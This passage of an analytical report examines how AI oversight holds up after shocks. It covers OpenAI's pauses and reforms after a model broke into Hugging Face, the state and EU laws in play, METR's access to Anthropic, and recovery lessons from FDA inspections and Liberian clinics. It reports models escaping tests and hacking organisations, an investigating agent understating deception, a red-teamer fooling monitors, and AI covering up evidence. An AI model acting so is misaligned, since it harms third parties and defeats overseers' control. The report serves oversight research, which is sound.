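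| Step | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handle the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and evaluations resume | A failed attempt to absorb | Staff used existing methods, but the danger remained |
| OpenAI halts tool-using work in July | None of the three by itself | It stopped work, probably including some oversight, to gain time |
| Safety work moves first, and staff move to security and alignment | Adapting | OpenAI rearranged people and computers to keep oversight going |
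| Two-week pause; largest run held | Adapting | Slower development gave oversight time to catch up |
| Monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluation of the most capable models; duty to pause | Transforming | Oversight gained a new function and more authority |
| Second pause | Adapting | OpenAI again traded research time for repairs |
| Offline training, central stop system, safety cases and staged reviews | Transforming, if OpenAI keeps to them | They change how the company develops every frontier model |

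Returning to the conditions of early July would have been a poor recovery, since those conditions allowed the incident. After this kind of shock, transformation is closer to a minimum requirement than an extra. The pauses attracted the most attention, but they have no lasting effect unless the company uses the time to make a permanent change.

### What outsiders have confirmed

The break-in itself is beyond reasonable doubt, because Hugging Face, the victim, found it independently. Fortune (2026) describes Hugging Face's 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, the stolen login details OpenAI had found matched those Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its findings, although CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

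METR and Redwood Research provided the most independent account of the models' behaviour, under the tight limits on questions, access and publication described earlier. They could examine activity only from 7 to 13 July, which covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the sighting in late May, the decision of 27 June or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. So outsiders investigated what the models did far more closely than why people failed to stop them. The second question matters more for oversight, but the public has only OpenAI's account of it, and OpenAI was still reviewing the matter when it published.

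The AI agents that helped the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 models, including the one that had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, their analysis understated an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour. METR had no specific evidence that this was deliberate, but investigators normally avoid asking a participant to summarise the evidence.

Containing the main model made it harder to study. A week after disclosing the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a reasonable way to prevent another escape, but it meant that METR could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to find out what had triggered the behaviour. Letting outside investigators test a secure copy under supervision would have kept the model contained while allowing them to study it, at some extra risk.

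There is much less outside evidence about the reforms. METR's October findings cover the monitoring OpenAI had in July, so they are better evidence of the problem than of the repair. The length of the pauses, the 20% cost and the 35-second halt were all reported by OpenAI itself. The public learned of the August pause after it had ended, so no one could check it as it happened. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the failed shutdown, which made its new rules look bad. But outsiders know of one failure and don't know how many alerts staff handled properly, so they can't work out how often the rules succeed.

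Outsiders have also continued to learn of incidents late, or before OpenAI confirmed them. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the authorities didn't learn of it until September. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed that case when TechSpot described it.

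### How Anthropic and Meta reacted

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have lost control of models during tests. TechSpot reports that Anthropic admitted its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and eWeek reports that Meta disclosed a case in which a model reached real organisations during an evaluation. All three companies made the problem public, but neither article describes what Anthropic or Meta changed afterwards.

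The best-documented difference is that OpenAI paused twice, while Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called for the industry to slow down so that safeguards could catch up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. The companies' written rules may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI's still required a halt at the "Critical" level and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

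A company that didn't pause may have had a less serious incident, better safeguards already in place, or a weaker reaction, so OpenAI's pause doesn't show that it learned more from its incident. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing, for each company, how long the activity lasted, whether the company or the victim noticed it first, which monitors were running, and what changed within a month. OpenAI has published most of this, which makes its failures easier to criticise than those of companies that have published less.

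### Do reforms after an incident last?

The space shuttle's history gives reason for caution. After Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office, but when Columbia broke up 17 years later, investigators found that it lacked that authority. We can't judge how often reforms fade from one organisation that suffered a second disaster.

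A recovery that depends on an emergency effort can end when the effort does. Measles vaccination in Liberia, for example, surged during the special campaigns of early 2015 and dropped again once they ended. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment after the incident, and its oversight could weaken in a similar way if they return to their old jobs before the new systems can run without them.

OpenAI introduced its rules only weeks or months ago, too recently to tell whether they will fade. The failed shutdown in September isn't evidence that they have faded, because it was their first known test and they may never have worked properly. OpenAI responded by building a better way to stop models, which suggests that a second incident can lead a company to repair the reforms it made after the first. However, maintaining reforms this way would mean going through more harmful incidents.

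Cutting training off from the internet seems likely to be a more lasting reform than monitoring. Once engineers have done it, someone has to deliberately reconnect training, and the November statement gives outsiders a clear rule to hold OpenAI to. Monitoring continually uses computing power and needs staff who can respond day and night. A company could quietly reduce it by sampling less of the work or by raising the capability level at which the rule applies.

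TechSpot reports that the Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation. While the investigation continues, OpenAI has a strong reason to keep its promises, so its behavior after the investigation ends will be more informative. If OpenAI regularly published the share of tool-using work that it monitors and the share of serious alerts that led to a pause within 30 minutes, outsiders could see whether either figure starts to fall.

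## Do legal duties, automation and outside evaluators keep oversight running?

Public attention currently supports the reforms that OpenAI made after July 2026, but that attention will eventually fade. A practice is more likely to last if a law requires it, if software performs it automatically, or if an outside organisation would notice it had stopped. Laws, software and outside evaluators have all kept some oversight going since 2025, but each has also failed at least once.

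### What the laws require

| Rule | Main duties for the largest developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
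| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties to publish a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Write a safety framework; give the EU's AI Office a report on each model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; use independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Voluntary way to comply with AI Act duties that have applied since August 2025 |

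A legal duty helps because the report has to be filed by a certain date no matter who runs the safety team. California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so quietly abandoning a promise can break the law. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but the AI Act's duties still apply to the company.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The EU's ceiling is 3% of turnover, at least 15 times that share.

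Federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and five months later OpenAI was still organising its compliance around California's law.

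New York weakened its AI law before it took effect. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which mainly requires disclosure. The law's start date was set for 2027, so it imposed no duties during any of the crises of 2026.

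### Which of OpenAI's practices became duties?

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it as OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

The new document ties several practices to the law. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. It will assess the framework at least once every 12 months and, for the EU, draw up a repair plan if it finds it hasn't followed the rules. Every six months it will decide whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even if customers are still using the old one.

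These duties don't depend on particular people. OpenAI lists seven people or groups who may propose changes to the framework, including the head of safety systems and the head of Preparedness. By early August both had reportedly left those posts, but the legal department oversees updates, so the process could continue without them.

The law also seems to have led OpenAI to resume covering a risk it had dropped. In April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks for developers to assess, and it is also one of the four in OpenAI's new framework. So far the change is mostly on paper, since OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and is still working out how to assess the risk.

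Other practices, such as consulting outside experts, remain voluntary. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases". The requirement to halt development at the "Critical" level is in the Preparedness Framework, and the monitoring rules that followed the Hugging Face attack are company policy. If California's duty to comply covers only the framework that a company designates under the Act, OpenAI could drop the halt requirement without breaking the law. Keeping a separate document for legal purposes may therefore reduce the commitments that the law protects.

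In an early allegation under the Californian law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken the law. OpenAI maintained that its older framework allowed the release. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A company's duty to follow its own framework is hard to enforce when the framework is ambiguous, and the company has an interest in reading it narrowly.

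Another weakness is that California's duty to report incidents didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An attack stopped early will usually fall below that threshold, even though it may be a useful warning.

California's protection for employees who raise concerns also has a gap. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to private evaluators such as METR. OpenAI told Tomek Korbak that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and the Act wouldn't obviously protect an employee in that position.

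It is hard to know how much the law has improved publication. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 after reorganising its safety staff, but by then California required a report with each new frontier model. Google and xAI had gone back to publishing promptly in November 2025, before the Act took effect. They may have been preparing for it, since the governor had signed it that September, or responding to criticism.

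### Safeguards built into software

Automated safeguards can keep working after the people who made them leave. A classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, runs until someone switches it off or something breaks, while manual review stops as soon as the reviewers are too busy. Similarly, HIV patients who had several months of pills at home could keep taking them when clinics were disrupted.

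Shared tools can also help oversight continue when one organisation runs into trouble. The UK institute released Inspect, its software for running AI evaluations, as open source in May 2024. Nine months later the government renamed the institute and narrowed its remit, but Inspect remained available and outside evaluators kept building on it. METR had its own platform, Vivaria, but moved to Inspect and advised others against using Vivaria for new projects. METR (2026) has since released another of its platforms, Hawk, as open source.

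Open source only guarantees that people can copy a tool, and someone still has to fix its bugs and keep it working with new models. Vivaria's code is public too, but a team that relied on it would eventually have to maintain it alone or move its tests to another tool. Inspect has survived a change of policy, but it hasn't yet had to survive losing its maintainers, because a well-funded institute still backs it.

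Automated safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. According to a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological threats, though to no higher than "low". The gap lasted almost twice as long as the six months the risk report covered, so regular reporting did not guarantee that anyone would find it quickly.

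In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's report for revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. Other companies may have had similar gaps that they missed or chose not to disclose.

The length of such a gap depends on how often someone checks for faults and how good the check is. Suppose that a company checks a safeguard every T months, and that each check has a probability p of noticing a fault. A fault that begins at a random time then lasts, on average:

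T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p

If the company checks every six months and catches half of the faults each time, the average fault lasts nine months. A weekly check that also catches half would cut the average to about ten days. The weekly check could be as simple as sending the classifier a few messages it should block.

A test can also keep running, and keep counting as a completed evaluation, after it has stopped being useful. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, which means models score so highly that the tests no longer measure differences between them.

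A model may also try to get around the software that monitors it. In March 2026, a METR researcher playing a misbehaving model at Anthropic needed only modest effort to disable or fool the monitors. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to escape them. That depends on models continuing to write out their plans where monitors can read them. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security.

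Companies can also give safeguards to their customers. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) develops indicators of how companies that deploy AI agents affect society's ability to withstand the agents' failures. Monitoring tools and help with incidents help society cope with a failure. Limits on use, aggressive testing and open reporting reduce the risk of future failures. Widespread use of agents, especially in critical infrastructure, makes society more vulnerable.

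Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to Microsoft's public documents. This kind of assessment can show what a company has committed to in writing, but not whether a safeguard works or customers switch it on. Still, a monitoring tool that customers run themselves could keep working while its supplier reorganises its safety staff.

### How outside evaluators get access

METR gets access through agreements with individual companies. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Four of them took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents the companies used internally.

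Donors pay for METR's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and tokens (credit for using their models). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about seven times the US testing centre's yearly budget of $10 million, but METR may have to make it last several years.

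METR's dependence on companies for access is a bigger weakness than its funding, because a company that disliked a review could offer less access next time. Anthropic has not done this so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) said the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, criticising, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

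Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's arrangement as "employee-like access" and names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and office space. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike those examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there by invitation.

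METR worked at Anthropic under several sets of terms in the second half of 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. A larger METR team had extensive internal data for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes the newer terms for the embedded team in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

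| METR's work | Anthropic's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's feedback |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
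| Embedded team, announced on 15 October | No veto; can redact material in narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Too recent to judge |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review it could have vetoed, probably because little in it would have helped a competitor. The acceleration assessment drew on much more sensitive data. Under the newer terms, the categories of information Anthropic can withhold include customer data and information about model architectures, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. It could therefore still withhold important evidence, but METR could publicly object.

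### METR's findings at Anthropic

The acceleration assessment was unusually thorough. METR spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

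The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the company also had a commercial interest in secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report, but supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then see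 the evidence without the company's permission.

METR also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

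The public statement was consistent with that estimate, but readers could easily have assumed a much smaller number. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and published this conclusion on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic released the report.

Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's review may have contributed to this decision. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and securities law requires companies to disclose important risks to investors.

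Faster progress also weakens legal duties with fixed schedules. If models improve twice as fast, a yearly review of a safety framework has to cover what used to be two years of progress. METR measured this only at Anthropic, but California's and the EU's reporting schedules don't adjust to the pace of progress at any company.

### The limits of outside evaluation

If a company refuses access, an independent evaluator can usually test only publicly available models. xAI, for example, isn't among the partners that the evaluator METR lists. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give METR a right of access. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, so a company can't avoid the Commission's scrutiny by refusing METR access.

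Bollinger and colleagues propose monitoring that doesn't need a developer's cooperation. Researchers could collect conversations in which users report worrying behaviour, look for unexpected network connections, and compare what an AI agent tells its operators with what it does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users shared publicly. On their own, these methods can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and they would reveal little about a model that a company uses only internally. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable way to support independent monitoring.

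Even with excellent access, independent evaluators could reach the wrong conclusion. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is getting ahead of the science. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark.

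The industry also relies heavily on METR. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, is one of OpenAI's four pilot assessors, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and gives technical help to the European AI Office. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, and it published reviews of Anthropic in both months. A more serious breach could lead several companies to withdraw METR's access at the same time.

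### What supports each practice

In the table, "contract" means an agreement with a particular outside organisation, and "custom" means a practice that a company follows without a binding duty to do so. Most practices have more than one support, so a practice's survival doesn't prove that the support listed was the reason.

| Practice | Main support | Shock | Evidence that it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
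| Yearly review of OpenAI's legal framework | Law | Safety reorganisation, July 2026 | Untested: the legal department can run the process, but no result is public |
| System card with a major OpenAI release | Law since January 2026; custom before | The same reorganisation and David Robinson's resignation | Good: OpenAI published cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 |
| Halting development at a dangerous level | Custom, written into a company framework | Hugging Face attack; competition | Mixed: OpenAI slowed Astra, but Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause |
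| Anthropic's misuse classifiers | Software | None known | Poor: an eleven-month gap went unnoticed without a shock |
| Shared evaluation tools such as Inspect | Software, with paid maintainers | UK institute's new name and narrower remit, 2025 | Good, but Inspect has not lost its maintainers |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Contract | METR's critical review, May 2026 | Good for access, which increased; weaker for publication, because of the redactions |
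| Government testing before release in the US | Custom, under voluntary agreements | Changes of leadership at the US centre, 2026 | Fair: testing continued, but few results are public |
| Challenging a launch from inside OpenAI | One person's standing | Aleksander Mądry's reassignment, 2024 | Weak: one former employee said that nobody else in a safety role had such power at the time |

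## How is lost capacity rebuilt, and how long does it take?

An organisation that has lost oversight capacity may have to replace staff and their knowledge, regain access and authority, and win back the trust of the people it depends on. Access and authority can return fastest, because someone only has to change a decision. In June 2026, for example, the US government lifted its export controls on two Anthropic models after 18 days. Hiring usually takes months, and recruits may need years to learn what their predecessors knew. How long trust takes to return is the hardest to predict, because nobody can order people to trust an organisation.

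No one has measured how long all four take to rebuild in a single AI organisation. The best evidence on staff and knowledge comes from Liberia's clinics and American drug inspectors.

### Liberia's clinics after Ebola

After Ebola, Liberia had 2.1 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 10,000 people, according to Wagenaar and colleagues. The World Health Organization's minimum standard is 23. Replacing the 8% who had died would have raised the figure only to about 2.3, which would barely have reduced the shortage.

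The government aimed for more than that, and in 2016 it launched a national programme of about 4,000 community health assistants to serve some 1.2 million people who lived more than five kilometres from a clinic. Assistants treat common childhood illnesses and refer serious cases. They can start work after months of training, while a doctor needs years. The AI equivalent might be a junior tester who runs established evaluations and passes odd results to a specialist, which would free the specialist's time but not increase the number of specialists.

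The last of the ten tracked services recovered in November 2016, 18 months after the outbreak ended. A student who began a three-year nursing course after the outbreak would still have been studying, so new nurses can't explain the recovery. Much of it probably came from returning patients, many of whom had stayed away out of distrust. In this case, trust seems to have recovered sooner than the supply of trained staff.

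In the eight months after attendance recovered, the clinics made up roughly 66,000 of the 776,000 lost visits, or 9%. At that pace, making up the rest would have taken another seven years. These estimates are very imprecise, and many of the lost visits were presumably for illnesses that had since passed.

Some of the missed care could not be made up. At the end of 2016, the clinics were still about 15,000 short on check-ups for mothers within six weeks of birth. Extra check-ups in 2017 could have erased that shortfall, but they would have gone to different women.

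### Children who missed their vaccines

Vaccination is easier to catch up on, because a late dose still protects a child. But Arsenault and colleagues estimated that catch-up campaigns might not have reached every child who missed a vaccine early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Between April and December 2020, 131,652 fewer children than expected received the third dose of a five-in-one vaccine in Chile, Ethiopia, Mexico, Nepal and South Africa. By June 2021, Mexico was again giving as many of these doses as before the pandemic.

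Worldwide recovery took longer. According to WHO and UNICEF estimates, the share of infants who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, then rose to 85% by 2024. But this rate covers only each year's infants, so it could return to 86% without anyone vaccinating the children who missed their doses in 2020. WHO, UNICEF and the vaccine alliance Gavi started a separate campaign in 2023, the Big Catch-Up, to reach these older children.

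An AI testing team could make the same mistake by assuming that returning to its normal schedule restores full coverage. To catch up, it would need a list of the tests it skipped and time set aside to run them.

### Drug inspections after the 2020 pause

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer parallel to AI oversight, because its investigators look for dangerous faults in companies' products and factories. In March 2020 it paused most inspections of drug manufacturers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked the aftermath in *Drug Safety* (2024), the source of the figures in the table. The FDA's fiscal year begins in October.

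| Fiscal year | Foreign inspections | US inspections | Total | Change in total since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 | |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 | −55% |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 | −78% |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 | −54% |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 | −36% |

The FDA returned to normal operations in the United States in July 2021 and began to do so abroad in March 2022. Investigators could work again within two years, but in fiscal year 2023 they still carried out 36% fewer inspections than before the pandemic. FDA officials attributed this to a shortage of investigators.

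If the FDA had kept up its 2019 pace, it would have done about 3,700 more inspections over four years, which is more than two years' work. European regulators filled a small part of the gap. In 2023 the FDA used almost 200 of their reports in place of its own inspections, about 100 more than in 2019.

FDA inspections fell by 78% from 2019 to 2021, but the number that found problems serious enough for official action appears to have fallen by only about half. This estimate comes from applying the share of inspections with such findings, 13% in 2019 and 30% in 2021, to each year's total. The FDA had postponed routine inspections and kept those it considered most urgent, including visits to factories already under suspicion.

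Because of those postponements, more factories had gone five years without an inspection or had never had one, and visiting them took time the FDA had meant to spend on the riskiest sites. For 2024 it planned shorter inspections of some low-risk factories, and as a result the share of planned inspections going to higher-risk sites rose for the first time since the pandemic began. Four years after the pause, the backlog was still affecting the FDA's choice of sites.

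### Hiring without getting ahead

Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main pool of about 230 posts and lost the same number. Turnover was 22% in both 2022 and 2023, more than twice the rate in the inspection office as a whole.

The number of inspections fell even when each investigator who left was replaced. New investigators typically need two to three years before they can inspect a foreign factory alone, and in June 2024, 36% of the pool lacked that experience. Senior investigators also completed fewer inspections because they were training new ones. An agency that reported only its headcount would have missed most of this loss.

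Travel was the main reason investigators left. One spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China. Pay mattered too, but at least 42% of the investigators who moved to other FDA centres did so for the same salary. Managers had discussed reducing travel but hadn't drawn up a plan, because less travel would mean fewer inspections in the short term. GAO replied that the loss of experienced staff was already reducing the number of inspections.

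AI evaluation teams could easily have the same problem. If a company releases a model every few weeks, experienced testers never have a convenient month to rest or train anyone, and some leave as a result, which makes the next month even harder.

Some causes of the shortage also predated the pandemic. GAO found that the FDA's inspections of clinical research peaked in 2017 and then declined. In December 2025 the FDA had still not carried out GAO's recommendations on keeping investigators, according to GAO's report *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities*. The FDA had sent Congress a workforce plan in January 2024, but about a year later officials said it was out of date.

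### Had inspections recovered by 2026?

By FDA's own count of quality inspections, the total was back to within about 5% of its 2019 level some five and a half years after the pause. The count leaves out inspections FDA makes before approving a drug. *Somewhere in Time* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) puts it at over 1,300 for 2019. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2024) lists 522 inspections in 2022 and 766 in 2023, and its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for 2025 lists 972 in 2024 and 1,248 in 2025.

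Almost all of the increase in 2025 was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose from 540 to 546. The 2025 report was the first to include makers of medical gases, nearly all of them American, so this change in counting may account for part of the rise.

By then the agency had suffered a second shock, when the government announced plans in March 2025 to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, or 18% of the previous year's workforce. That November, *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reported that inspections of foreign food producers were at their lowest since 2011, excluding the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed the staff cuts. Two inspectors quoted in MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025) said the agency needed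 another 100 to 200 experienced investigators.

In November 2026, the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions after the departures of 2025. In August, the agency had acknowledged that travel demands can limit the number of inspections, and had promised to invest in training and careers (FDA, 2026). The recovery looks fragile because the agency had restored most of its drug inspections but not its workforce.

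### The arithmetic of a backlog

A team can also be back at full strength and still have all its missed work to do. The invented evaluation team described earlier missed 21 evaluations before it returned to 10 a month. If 10 new evaluations fall due each month, only output above 10 reduces the backlog:

Months to clear = backlog / (monthly output − new evaluations per month)

| Monthly output | Time to clear 21 missed evaluations |
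|---|---|
| 10 | Never |
| 11 | 21 months |
| 12 | 10.5 months |
| 15 | 4.2 months |

A little spare capacity greatly shortens the time needed to clear the backlog. Increasing output by 9%, from 11 evaluations a month to 12, halves that time.

Growing demand can use up that spare capacity before the team clears the backlog. Suppose the team completes 12 evaluations a month, while the number of new ones starts at 10 a month and rises by one every six months. The team clears 12 of the 21 evaluations in the backlog in the first six months and six more in the next six. New work then takes up all its time, with three old evaluations still undone, and after another six months the backlog starts to grow again.

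Hiring makes the backlog worse at first. Suppose a team receives ten evaluation requests a month and has ten experienced evaluators who each complete one a month, and it hires four more people. If each recruit takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time for six months, output drops to nine a month and the backlog grows from 21 to 27. All 14 people then work at full speed and clear it in just under seven months. The whole process takes about 13 months, so bosses who look only at the first six would think the manager was wrong to hire.

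Dropping tests that no longer matter is sometimes the quickest way to reduce a backlog. If 12 of the 21 missed evaluations concern models that the company has since retired, clearing the other nine takes four and a half months at 12 a month. The FDA took a milder step when it shortened inspections of low-risk factories. But the team should record which tests it dropped, because the backlog figures alone would not distinguish them from completed ones.

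### AI tests that come too late

The formula gives a late evaluation the same weight as an on-time one, but a test meant to inform a release decision can't do so after the launch. How useful a late test can still be depends largely on whether the company controls the model.

| Missed work | What is lost for good | What late work can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model that customers use through the company's servers | The chance to delay the launch | The company can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model |
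| Testing a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public | The chance to delay the launch; any hope of recalling every copy | Others can prepare for misuse; the developer can hold back the next model |
| Monitoring a model's internal use | The chance to interrupt misbehaviour | Staff can search stored logs and repair the damage |

Companies can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did when the export controls took effect. A test that is a month late could therefore still prevent most of the harm from a dangerous model, if nobody misused it in the first month. But withdrawing a model that customers rely on is more expensive than delaying it, so a company would probably want stronger evidence first.

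Late tests also help with the next model, because knowing what the current one can do makes a sudden jump in its successor's abilities easier to notice. If a late test finds something that the shortened test before release missed, the company learns that its short tests aren't good enough.

A company can catch up on missed monitoring more easily than on missed testing, as long as it has kept its records. Investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from logs. Storing logs and old versions of models is cheap compared with training new staff, and it lets the company make up more of the missed work later.

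A team with a backlog of tests should start with the most capable models in use, including those available only to the company's staff, and with tests whose results could still change a decision. The oldest missed tests may then come last.

### What documents cannot preserve

Experienced people know things they have never written down and perhaps couldn't. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this tacit knowledge among nuclear weapons designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers told them that computer models of an explosion were only approximate, and that knowing when to trust the results took judgement built up over years of designing and testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, later builders would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons, even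 if they had the old documents.

They also cited the history of the Soviet bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists did not test a copy until 1949. Producing the plutonium took much of that time, so the delay is weaker evidence than it seems. The designers' accounts also need some caution, because the designers had reason to say that their judgement was irreplaceable when governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests.

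In the 2000s, American engineers tried to make Fogbank, a secret warhead material last produced there in the 1980s. Congressional auditors found that the responsible agency had kept few records and that almost all the experts had left. The engineers' first attempts failed. Scientists at Los Alamos later explained that the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even careful notes might have left it out.

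AI evaluators probably have similar tacit knowledge. They learn how long to keep trying before they conclude that a model can't do something, and which strange results point to a broken test. A company can save the code for an evaluation and still lose this judgement. It can reduce the loss by recording failed attempts as well as final methods, and by having people work together before one of them leaves. Since 2022, the FDA has let new investigators accompany senior ones on foreign inspections early in their training.

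AI evaluation is a much younger field than weapons design, so there is less old knowledge to lose. Some of what an evaluator knew about the models of 2024 may be useless for those of 2026. A new team should therefore catch up sooner than new weapons designers could, but experienced evaluators who stop testing for a year will fall behind.

### Recruiting AI evaluators

The British government built an AI testing team in about a year. In June 2023, when Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published its first test results.

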